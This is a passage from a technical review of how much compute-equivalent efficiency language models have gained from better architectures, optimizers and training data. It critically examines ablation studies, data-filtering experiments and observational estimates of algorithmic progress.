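| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Tuned at 190 million, then scaled with width | About 1.4 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | Hyperball in place of weight decay | 1.2 to 1.3 |
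| Volkova and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | Tuned at 50 million, learning rate re-tuned at each size | 1.4 or 2.0, assumed constant |

### When bad tuning hides a growing gain

A weak baseline can also make a growing gain look like a shrinking one. Xin tested a variant of Muon that weakens its weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. With the same settings for both versions, switching to the variant was equivalent to using 1.52 times as much compute. After Xin tuned each version separately, the gain fell to 1.03 times. The shared settings had made the decay too strong for both versions, but this hurt ordinary Muon more.

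Xin repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models of 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters. With shared settings, the variant's advantage shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. With tuned settings, it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The best decay moved closer to the shared setting as the models grew, so the baseline's disadvantage from the shared setting shrank faster than the variant's real advantage grew.

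The models are tiny, the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best settings were apparently outside the range Xin tried, so the growth of the real advantage is uncertain. Tuning clearly had a much larger effect, which shows that a trend measured against a badly tuned baseline can have the wrong sign.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured several other components by ablation, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried at least three learning rates, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

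| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |

The activation is the function inside the feed-forward layers that lets them compute more than weighted sums. Position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention alone would ignore. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network, and applying it before each layer makes training more stable. RMSNorm is a simpler version of LayerNorm.

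Even these modest figures depend on the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the gain from rotary encoding that range from 10% to 70%, and they expect the gain to depend on text length. Their own experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens.

The gain from AdamW depends on batch size. The figure of 1.67 comes from batches of 64 sequences, or about 8,000 tokens, with settings chosen to suit SGD. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with batches of more than 128 sequences. Large training runs typically use batches of millions of tokens, so the gain from AdamW may be far larger there. The researchers found almost the same scaling exponent for AdamW and SGD, but that result applies to small batches.

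### Why the gains don't multiply

The Retro Transformer in the LSTM comparison reverts four of these choices together: activation, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the Modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33 times. For the full change from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

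They explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part this way would exaggerate each new part's contribution.

Suppose two components help only when used together, and the pair halves the compute needed. Removing either one from the modern model doubles the compute, so multiplying the results of the two separate tests gives a gain of 2 × 2 = 4×. But removing both still only doubles the compute, so the real gain is 2×.

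The error depends on which model the researcher starts from. Adding either component alone to the old model would have shown no gain, and multiplying those results would have predicted a combined factor of 1 instead of 2. If either component is enough to get the full gain, removing one from the modern model makes no difference, so multiplying the results predicts 1. Adding one to the old model gives the full factor of 2, so multiplying the results predicts 4.

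The published comparison is weaker evidence for a large overlap than it appears, because its numbers come from different methods. The ablation gains come from individual training curves, whereas 1.33 comes from scaling laws fitted to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP. On the fitted curve, the Modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, well below the compute of those runs. The printed constants also give almost no gain at that loss, rather than 1.33, although rounding in the exponents could explain the discrepancy.

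Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that the gain is 2.7 instead of 1.33 when measured from individual training curves. The 2.7 figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison with the predicted 3.55, and it reduces the shortfall from a factor of 2.7 to 1.3.

The comparison with the LSTM adds little independent evidence. Dividing the predicted total gain of 21.7 by 3.55 gives about 6.1, the gain used for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Multiplying that by the measured 1.33 gives 8.1, close to the measured total of 7.9, so almost all of the second shortfall repeats the first. With individual curves, the total gain over the LSTM is 5.9, so the step to the Retro Transformer is 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2. The predicted total is then 2.2 × 3.55, or 7.8, which again exceeds the measured total by a factor of 1.3.

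The choice also affects the reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a factor of 2.6 for changes they treat as scale-invariant. That factor roughly matches the product of 1.33 for these components and an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Using 2.7 instead of 1.33 would double the total to about 6,800-fold. Scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, though their share on a logarithmic scale would fall from 88% to about 81%.

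Experiments that started from an older model found little overlap between gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added components to a simplified version of GPT-2 with about 50 million parameters. Layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84 times, rotary encoding 1.87 times, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, 1.06 times. Multiplying these gives 3.65, close to the 3.48 measured with all three together. Overlap therefore seems to depend on the components and the starting model, so no standard discount applies when multiplying gains.

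### Are these gains really scale-invariant?

Gundlach and colleagues call the changes between the Retro and Modern Transformers scale-invariant because their fitted exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are nearly equal. But this small difference implies that the gain grows slowly with the Modern Transformer's compute budget C. It grows as C^(0.093/0.089 − 1), or about C^0.045, which is 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Because the exponents are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 8% to 14%.

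Compute grows by a factor of about 10 million from the scale of the ablations to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A gain that grew 11% with each tenfold increase in compute would double over that range, while the LSTM's disadvantage grows several hundredfold. "Scale-invariant" is therefore a reasonable approximation next to the LSTM result, but a poor one for judging whether a set of components improves efficiency by a factor of 1.3 or 2.7.

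Gundlach and colleagues also didn't run a separate scaling experiment for each component, so the similar exponents describe only the combined effect of the four changes. They infer that each change alone has a negligible effect on the exponent, but one gain could grow with scale while another shrinks.

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual components at two model sizes, training each model for 50,000 steps. They call a method "compute-independent" if it helps at both sizes, even if the gain changes. On the larger model, which had about 110 million parameters, the gain from layer normalization was 1.42, down from 1.84 on the smaller one. The gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87 to 1.35, and the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a co-author, summarised the result as a gain of about 3.5 on a model of about 165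 million parameters, but Sanderson and colleagues report that gain only for the smaller model.

The reported losses don't support such a sharp decline. The three components together lowered the best loss by 0.14 on the small model and by 0.26 on the larger one. A bigger improvement at a lower loss would normally mean a larger compute gain. The figures for sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, are also inconsistent. On the larger model it reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, yet its reported gain is 0.96. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1. These experiments are better evidence that the components help small models than that their benefit shrinks with scale.

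## Training data: gains that depend on model size and on the test

Better training text also lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, and that most changes to optimizers and architectures matter far less. Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, counts better data as part of algorithmic progress and admits that this makes the name a bit of a misnomer. Testing Millidge's claim requires comparing models trained on different text, and training loss is no use for that comparison.

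### Why loss can't compare datasets

A model's loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. A model trained and tested on one sentence copied a billion times would reach a loss near zero but be unable to predict any other text. Gundlach and colleagues could compare the LSTM with the Transformer because both learned from the same text and so had the same irreducible loss. Two datasets generally have different irreducible losses and different scaling exponents, so a lower loss on one may only mean that its text is easier to predict.

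Testing both models on a third text makes their losses comparable, but it favours the model whose training data happens to resemble that text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. It studies a common kind of filter, in which a small classifier is trained to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps only the web pages that score highest. In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the loss on the trusted collection usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

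The classifier causes this by scoring each page on how much more likely the page is to come from the trusted collection than from the ordinary web. Pages unlike ordinary web text score higher, so the filtered data underrepresents the parts of the trusted collection that resemble it. The same filter at the same budget therefore has a compute-equivalent gain above 1 on the science questions and below 1 on the trusted text.

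Most researchers compare datasets by benchmark scores, which measure something a user might want. A published gain from data therefore depends on the choice of benchmark, as well as on the reference and the compute budget.

### One filter, many multipliers

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how much the measured gain depends on the test. In this 2025 study, researchers at Apple trained over 500 models on different selections of web text. For each selection and benchmark, they fitted one curve relating model size and training tokens to the error in predicting the correct answers, and a second relating that error to accuracy. These curves let them calculate how much more compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to reach the same accuracy.

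The table gives their results for three filters that each kept the top 10% of the same web collection. DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways of selecting training text under fixed training recipes. The other two use the Apple team's method, BETR, which picks pages that resemble benchmark questions. One version matches pages to the ten benchmarks used for the scores, and the other matches them to 39 different benchmarks.

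| Benchmark | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, 39 other benchmarks | BETR, same ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Average accuracy on all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

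Training on DCLM-Baseline improves results on school science as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but it does not improve results on physical reasoning. The average gain across the ten benchmarks is equivalent to 2.6 times the compute, which matches neither result, and a different set of ten benchmarks would have given a different average.

The gain also depends on the reference data. On a second web collection, which includes text rewritten by language models, the gain from DCLM-Baseline on ARC-Easy was 3.2 instead of 10.2. The unfiltered version of that collection was already better, so the filter had less to improve. Each multiplier is also an average over a range of accuracies, so it doesn't show whether the gain changes with compute.

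BETR's advantage reversed when the Apple researchers tested it on different benchmarks. They trained models with 6.7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model trained on data chosen to resemble the ten benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher than DCLM-Baseline on those ten, but 2.1 points lower on the 39 others.

### Seven years of recipes and datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The collections range from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

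Patel and Han trained models on combinations of data and recipe at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They kept the tokenizer and text length the same throughout and looked for the best model size for each combination. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten mostly multiple-choice tests from the research institute Ai2. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

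Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data collection at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, to see whether the newer recipes needed the newer data. A simple model, in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score, explained 88% of the variance. The rest is noise and interaction between the two. They conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent.

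That is true of the scores but apparently not of the compute. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year from changing both, or only about 15-fold over six years. Their one-standard-deviation range, 1.49 to 1.65 a year, corresponds to 11- to 20-fold over the six years.

Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute only if scores rise along parallel straight lines against the logarithm of compute. Otherwise, the second gain has to be measured at the smaller budget that the first gain allows. With the 2025 data, a run of about 8 × 10^17 FLOP matches a 10^19 FLOP run on the old data. If the newer recipe multiplies effective compute by only 1.25 at that smaller budget, the combined gain is 15. Patel and Han don't report this figure, and noisy scores may explain part of the gap, but the total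 gain is clearly not 44.

Two odd results again show that the choice of test matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of what models learn from those sources. The training recipe of the 2022 model GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it reached a lower loss on held-out educational text.

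The largest budget in the experiment is about 1,300 times smaller than the typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio between data and models holds at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text displaces something useful, but a large model may have room for both. Large runs also need far more text, particularly when developers train well past the Chinchilla ratio. Strict filtering would leave so little text that they would have to repeat it dozens of times.

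Model research, by contrast, may have mattered mostly by making large runs possible. As models and chip clusters grow, gradients can explode and memory can run out. A change that prevents these problems may save almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the old method works well, but be essential at 10^25 FLOP.

Because the 2019 collection, OpenWebText, is small, the gain from data measured against it could grow with compute even if filtering became less useful. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about six billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP uses about 210 billion, so a developer would have to repeat OpenWebText 23 times. The newer collections would then have an advantage in size as well as quality.

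### When filtering stops helping

DataComp-LM trained models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters and found that filtering with a trained classifier was key to building a good dataset. An earlier experiment on models that match images with captions suggested that such a result might not hold at every training budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) started from 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that kept 10% of them. After training on 128 million samples, the model trained on filtered data was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, the model trained on unfiltered data was better. By that point, the first model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and Goyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to examples becoming less useful as they are repeated.

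Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the Apple researchers found a similar trend in language models that saw each text only once. On one collection, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23. Their fitted rule for this percentage is 0.00004 · C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOP. For the other collection, the rule is 0.006 · C^0.14, which gives only 10% at 10^23 FLOP. If extrapolated, the two rules reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP respectively. The Apple researchers warn that a power law may fail as the share approaches 100%, and the large disagreement between the rules is another good reason not to extrapolate that far. Both collections had also already been lightly filtered, so keeping 100% of the text would not mean training on the raw web.

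In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters used in DataComp-LM to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter, which only checks for common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a combination of simple rules, kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary, and measured the average loss on three other collections of English text.

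The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six training sets at low compute but the best at high compute, where the largest model trained on it reached a loss of 3.37. It became the best only with both a large model and long training. Even after 100 billion tokens, the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered sample than with the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters.

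With unfiltered text as the reference, the gain from a filter therefore starts above 1, falls to 1 where the curves cross, and then drops below 1. Once training on the unfiltered text reaches a loss that training on the filtered text can't, the gain is undefined. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises instead.

The small size of the filtered sets does not appear to explain the raw sample's advantage. The strictest set contained only about 14 million tokens, which any large model would exhaust quickly, but when Mohri and colleagues enlarged it to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had, the raw sample still gave better results with enough training. They also added extra web pages with the words in random order to the raw sample. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually improved in all but the most extreme case. A large model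 can apparently learn from which words occur together, even in scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm than noise, but found few of them in a small check of pages related to exam questions.

Developers have far more than 670 million tokens, so the crossing for the whole archive matters more in practice. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb on larger samples and added a model with seven billion parameters. For the one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through two billion tokens and ten passes through ten billion. A sample 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. They extrapolated to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both estimates put the crossing near 10^30 FLOP.

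10^30 FLOP is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest training run. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support for this figure than it looks, because they assume very different models. One assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which means a model of 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes through the archive. The other assumes four passes, which means 170 trillion parameters. Each fit also has at most one point per model size and extrapolates to an archive 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample. The crossing is well established for small samples, but the figure of 10^30 is a rough guess. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

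Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, give a reason to expect the crossing to come late. They compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, a dataset ten times larger that contains it. The smaller, repeated dataset gave higher benchmark scores at budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, as long as they increased the weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, doubling the decay raised the ten-pass score from 0.489 to 0.523. Without that adjustment, repetition would have looked more harmful than it is, just as Muon looked worse at scale when its decay stayed fixed.

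The two studies are compatible. In the ten-pass comparison, Fang and colleagues used benchmarks instead of loss and went through the larger set only once. They expect heavy repetition of the smaller set to do worse than training on the larger one once data is much scarcer than compute. Together, their results and Apple's support filtering at the budgets tested so far, but filtering less strictly as budgets grow.

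### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Data is also one of several factors in a widely quoted 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. The figure comes from *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described in January 2026 the progress of nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models. He estimated the 2019 cost at about $43,000 by multiplying 32 TPU v3 chips by 168 hours and by $8 an hour. He took those inputs from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on the website Hugging Face, so this is an outside estimate, not a figure from OpenAI's accounts. His own run cost $73, for about three hours on eight H100 chips at roughly $24 an hour for all eight.

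The target was GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks that comes from DataComp-LM. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests a split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more computation per dollar each year, over seven years |
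| Learning algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's guess |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit. Only the first has a source, which gives a general trend rather than a comparison of the two kinds of chip. Halving the factor for data and doubling the one for algorithms would give the same total. Byrnes says that he didn't check the split in detail and has no experience of training language models. He gives data a large share because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-edu, a carefully selected collection of educational text, and because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning.

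Only part of the factor of 600 is a compute-equivalent gain, because cheaper chips and faster code don't change how many operations the model needs. In Byrnes's split, only algorithms and data reduce that number, together by a factor of 40. Patel and Han's later experiment gives a combined factor of about 15, on a different set of tests and over six years instead of seven. The experiment supports Byrnes's guess that data contributed more than algorithms, at least for small models and tests of this kind.

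Later changes to nanochat give a more direct measurement. In March 2026, a run that replaced FineWeb-edu with ClimbMix, a newer dataset from Nvidia, cut the record time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, about a 1.4-fold speedup. Its CORE score was slightly lower than the previous record's, though still above GPT-2's, so part of the speedup may come from stopping closer to the target. This gain is relative to a dataset that was already heavily filtered, whereas Byrnes's factor of 8 is relative to the text that GPT-2 used in 2019.

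## Estimates drawn from published models

Training old and new methods side by side is expensive, so most estimates of yearly progress use published models. A researcher collects each model's date, training compute and score, then estimates how much of the improvement compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of this kind, that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months.

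### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on at least one of three standard test texts. Two come from Wikipedia, and the third is an older collection called Penn Treebank. To stop a few papers from dominating the main analysis, they used at most three models from each paper.

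They then took the Chinchilla formula for the loss and let each term shrink at a steady rate over time:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b describe how fast better methods reduce the two terms. In most versions, including the preferred one, the researchers set E to zero because they couldn't determine it from their data.

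A run at time t performs as well as a run at the reference date with e^(a·t/α) times as many parameters and e^(b·t/β) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed for a given loss falls each year by a factor of

e^(a/α + b/β)

The fitted values in the first version of the paper are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The factor is therefore e^(0.06 + 0.90), or about 2.6 a year, which means the compute required halves every 8.7 months. The paper's figure of 8.4 months is the median of many fits to resampled data. Taken literally, these values mean that nearly all the progress came from learning more from each token. But fits with a higher value for a have a lower value for b, so neither differs significantly from zero on its own, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

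Ho and colleagues tested about 90 variants of the formula. Their estimate and its interval depend on the version of the paper and on whether the results come from one variant or several pooled together.

| Version and fit | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred variant | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 |
| March 2024, ten best variants | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 |
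| Conference version, preferred variant | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 3.9 |
| Conference version, variants pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 3.0 |

The first abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The abstract of the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, but the paper's main text gives that same range as a 95% interval. The wider range corresponds to a yearly factor of about 1.5 to 64. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho explains that the interval widened after a data update, and that a code bug found by Parker Whitfill made little difference to the results.

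The reference algorithm in this estimate is the typical published method of the starting year, a statistical average of LSTMs, Transformers and other designs. The yearly factor doesn't depend on compute, because N and D cancel out. The estimated gain is therefore the same at 10^17 FLOP as at 10^25, although about 80% of the language models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

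Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check by looking for later models that matched a well-known older one with less compute, and the results depended somewhat on the target. The compute needed to match GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia. They considered these figures less reliable than those from their main model because few models have both nearly the same performance and known training compute.

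### Why time and compute are hard to separate

Suppose that reducible loss falls by 12% a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and that all models from the same year have the same compute budget. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, effective compute has to grow 12.9-fold a year to produce that fall in loss. Training compute accounts for a factor of 4.1, so better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3.1. With an exponent of 0.07, algorithms account for a factor of only 1.5, and with 0.09 they contribute almost nothing. All three explanations fit the data equally well.

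Published models from the same year differ in size, which helps researchers estimate the effect of scale separately from that of better algorithms. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate because developers improved algorithms and increased compute at the same time.

Gains that grow with compute make the problem worse. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases as compute budgets rise, and a formula with a time trend counts that increase as the effect of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress.

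The 2024 study did estimate the Transformer's contribution separately, by letting it multiply the loss by a fixed factor. The first version found a 4.6% reduction in reducible loss, equivalent to 7.2 times the compute at 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 times at 10^22. The conference version gives 9.6 and 8.4. These are far below the gains of hundreds or thousands that Gundlach's fitted curves imply at such budgets. A fixed factor can only describe an average advantage, however. If the advantage grows with scale, the fit has to assign the growth to the time trend or to the benefit of compute. (Gundlach and colleagues credit the 2024 study with a 60-fold estimate for the Transformer, but the 61-fold figure in that study is Hernandez and Brown's result for a translation task.)

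One way to test this explanation is to re-estimate the time trend without the Transformers. When Ho and colleagues did this, the central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that models needed more compute each year for the same performance, so the remaining data can't show whether there was any progress.

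Three other variants, which allowed progress to change the scaling exponents, fitted held-out data about as well as the preferred variant. The evidence therefore didn't settle whether the gain depends on scale, so the choice between the two assumptions was largely a modelling decision.

Extending Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They warn that the total neglects scale dependence, because some older improvements may stop helping in large training runs and some newer ones may do little in small runs. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

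### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the differences between models from the same year can mislead as well. The eight-month model makes the quality of algorithms depend only on the date, so it treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how far a developer is ahead of or behind the trend. Leaving out the irreducible loss and the parameter term to keep the algebra short, the formula becomes

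ln L = ln B − β·ln D − b·t − β·ε

A researcher can observe the loss, the amount of data D and the date, but not ε. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, both the data and the algorithms lower the loss as D increases, but the fit attributes the whole drop to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimate of b too low, so the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors reverse and the estimated rate is too high.

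Such a correlation is likely because developers choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. Its direction is less clear. It could be positive because companies with the largest datasets may also employ the best researchers, or negative because a company with much better algorithms might already lead the market with a modest dataset and have little reason to use more data.

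To judge the possible size of the bias, Whitfill compares the fitted β of 0.04 with a value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays the same. Putting 0.37 in the denominator of b/β divides the growth rate of efficiency by about nine, so a halving time of eight months would become six years. Required compute would fall by about 11% a year instead of almost two-thirds, and efficiency would have improved by a factor of about 3 from 2014 to 2023 instead of 22,000.

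Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that the exponent of 0.37 comes from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Using Hoffmann's original exponent of 0.28 instead would give a factor of seven.

Another reason for the small exponents is that the formula omits the irreducible loss, E. In Hoffmann's formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has a total loss of about 2.19, of which only 0.34 comes from limited data. That part falls with data with an exponent of 0.28, but the total loss falls with an exponent of only about 0.04. A formula without E therefore tends to produce small exponents even when there is no selection. Omitting E would shrink the time coefficient in the same way, so the ratio of the time coefficient to the exponent, which gives the rate of progress, might hardly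 change. Ho and colleagues found similar exponents and halving times when they included E, but their data barely constrained its value, so the check isn't decisive.

The controlled experiments also make a total gain of threefold implausible. In their smallest comparison, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain for the modern Transformer over the LSTM, without counting any improvement in data.

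A smaller bias could still matter. Whitfill simulated it with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, assuming a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume. Researchers could avoid the problem by running experiments, or by finding something that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting their algorithms.

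### Benchmark scores in place of loss

Newer models rarely come with comparable loss figures, so later studies use benchmarks. The best models reach nearly perfect scores on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each of 179 models a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and gets closer to 100% as its capability rises above the difficulty.

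With one capability number per model, the researchers could relate capability to training compute F:

capability = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the study estimated the slope k from families of models, each trained by one company with the same recipe at several sizes. This also avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because hidden quality is roughly constant within a family. The average k for Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold algorithmic progress a year.

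Each family has only four models, which weakens the estimates. Slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 gave rates of 5, 4 and 20, respectively. A flatter slope implies a smaller gain from compute, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Other ways of analysing the data also changed the result considerably.

| Method | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from LLaMA families, record-setting models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
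| Slope from LLaMA families, models with the highest b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, record-setting models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Cheapest models at a fixed capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The narrow ranges for the slope estimated from all models are misleading. Newer models are larger and better designed, so this slope includes some of the benefit of better algorithms as well as the effect of compute. According to the study, this biases the estimated rate of progress downwards.

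All the methods that use a slope assume that progress raises the line without changing its slope, k. An appendix considers a change in k. If a new method increases k by a quarter and performs the same as the old one at 10^21 FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain for a training run of F FLOP is (F/10^21)^0.25, which is 3.2 at 10^23 FLOP and 10 at 10^25. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, an analyst who assumes the old slope will find that b keeps rising after this one-off change and will report progress of 42% a year.

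If slopes have changed, capability at a fixed compute budget should have risen faster at large budgets than at small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports the yearly rise in capability for 19 narrow ranges of compute. The rise was 1.6 units near 10^23 FLOP, as low as 0.1 at slightly larger budgets, and 1.2 near 4 × 10^26 FLOP. These rates show no steady trend as compute increases, but each range contains only 3 to 10 models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to test for scale dependence.

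### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest rates come from tracking the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, does this for models from 2023 to 2025, measuring performance with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. At each level of the index, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of progress at that level.

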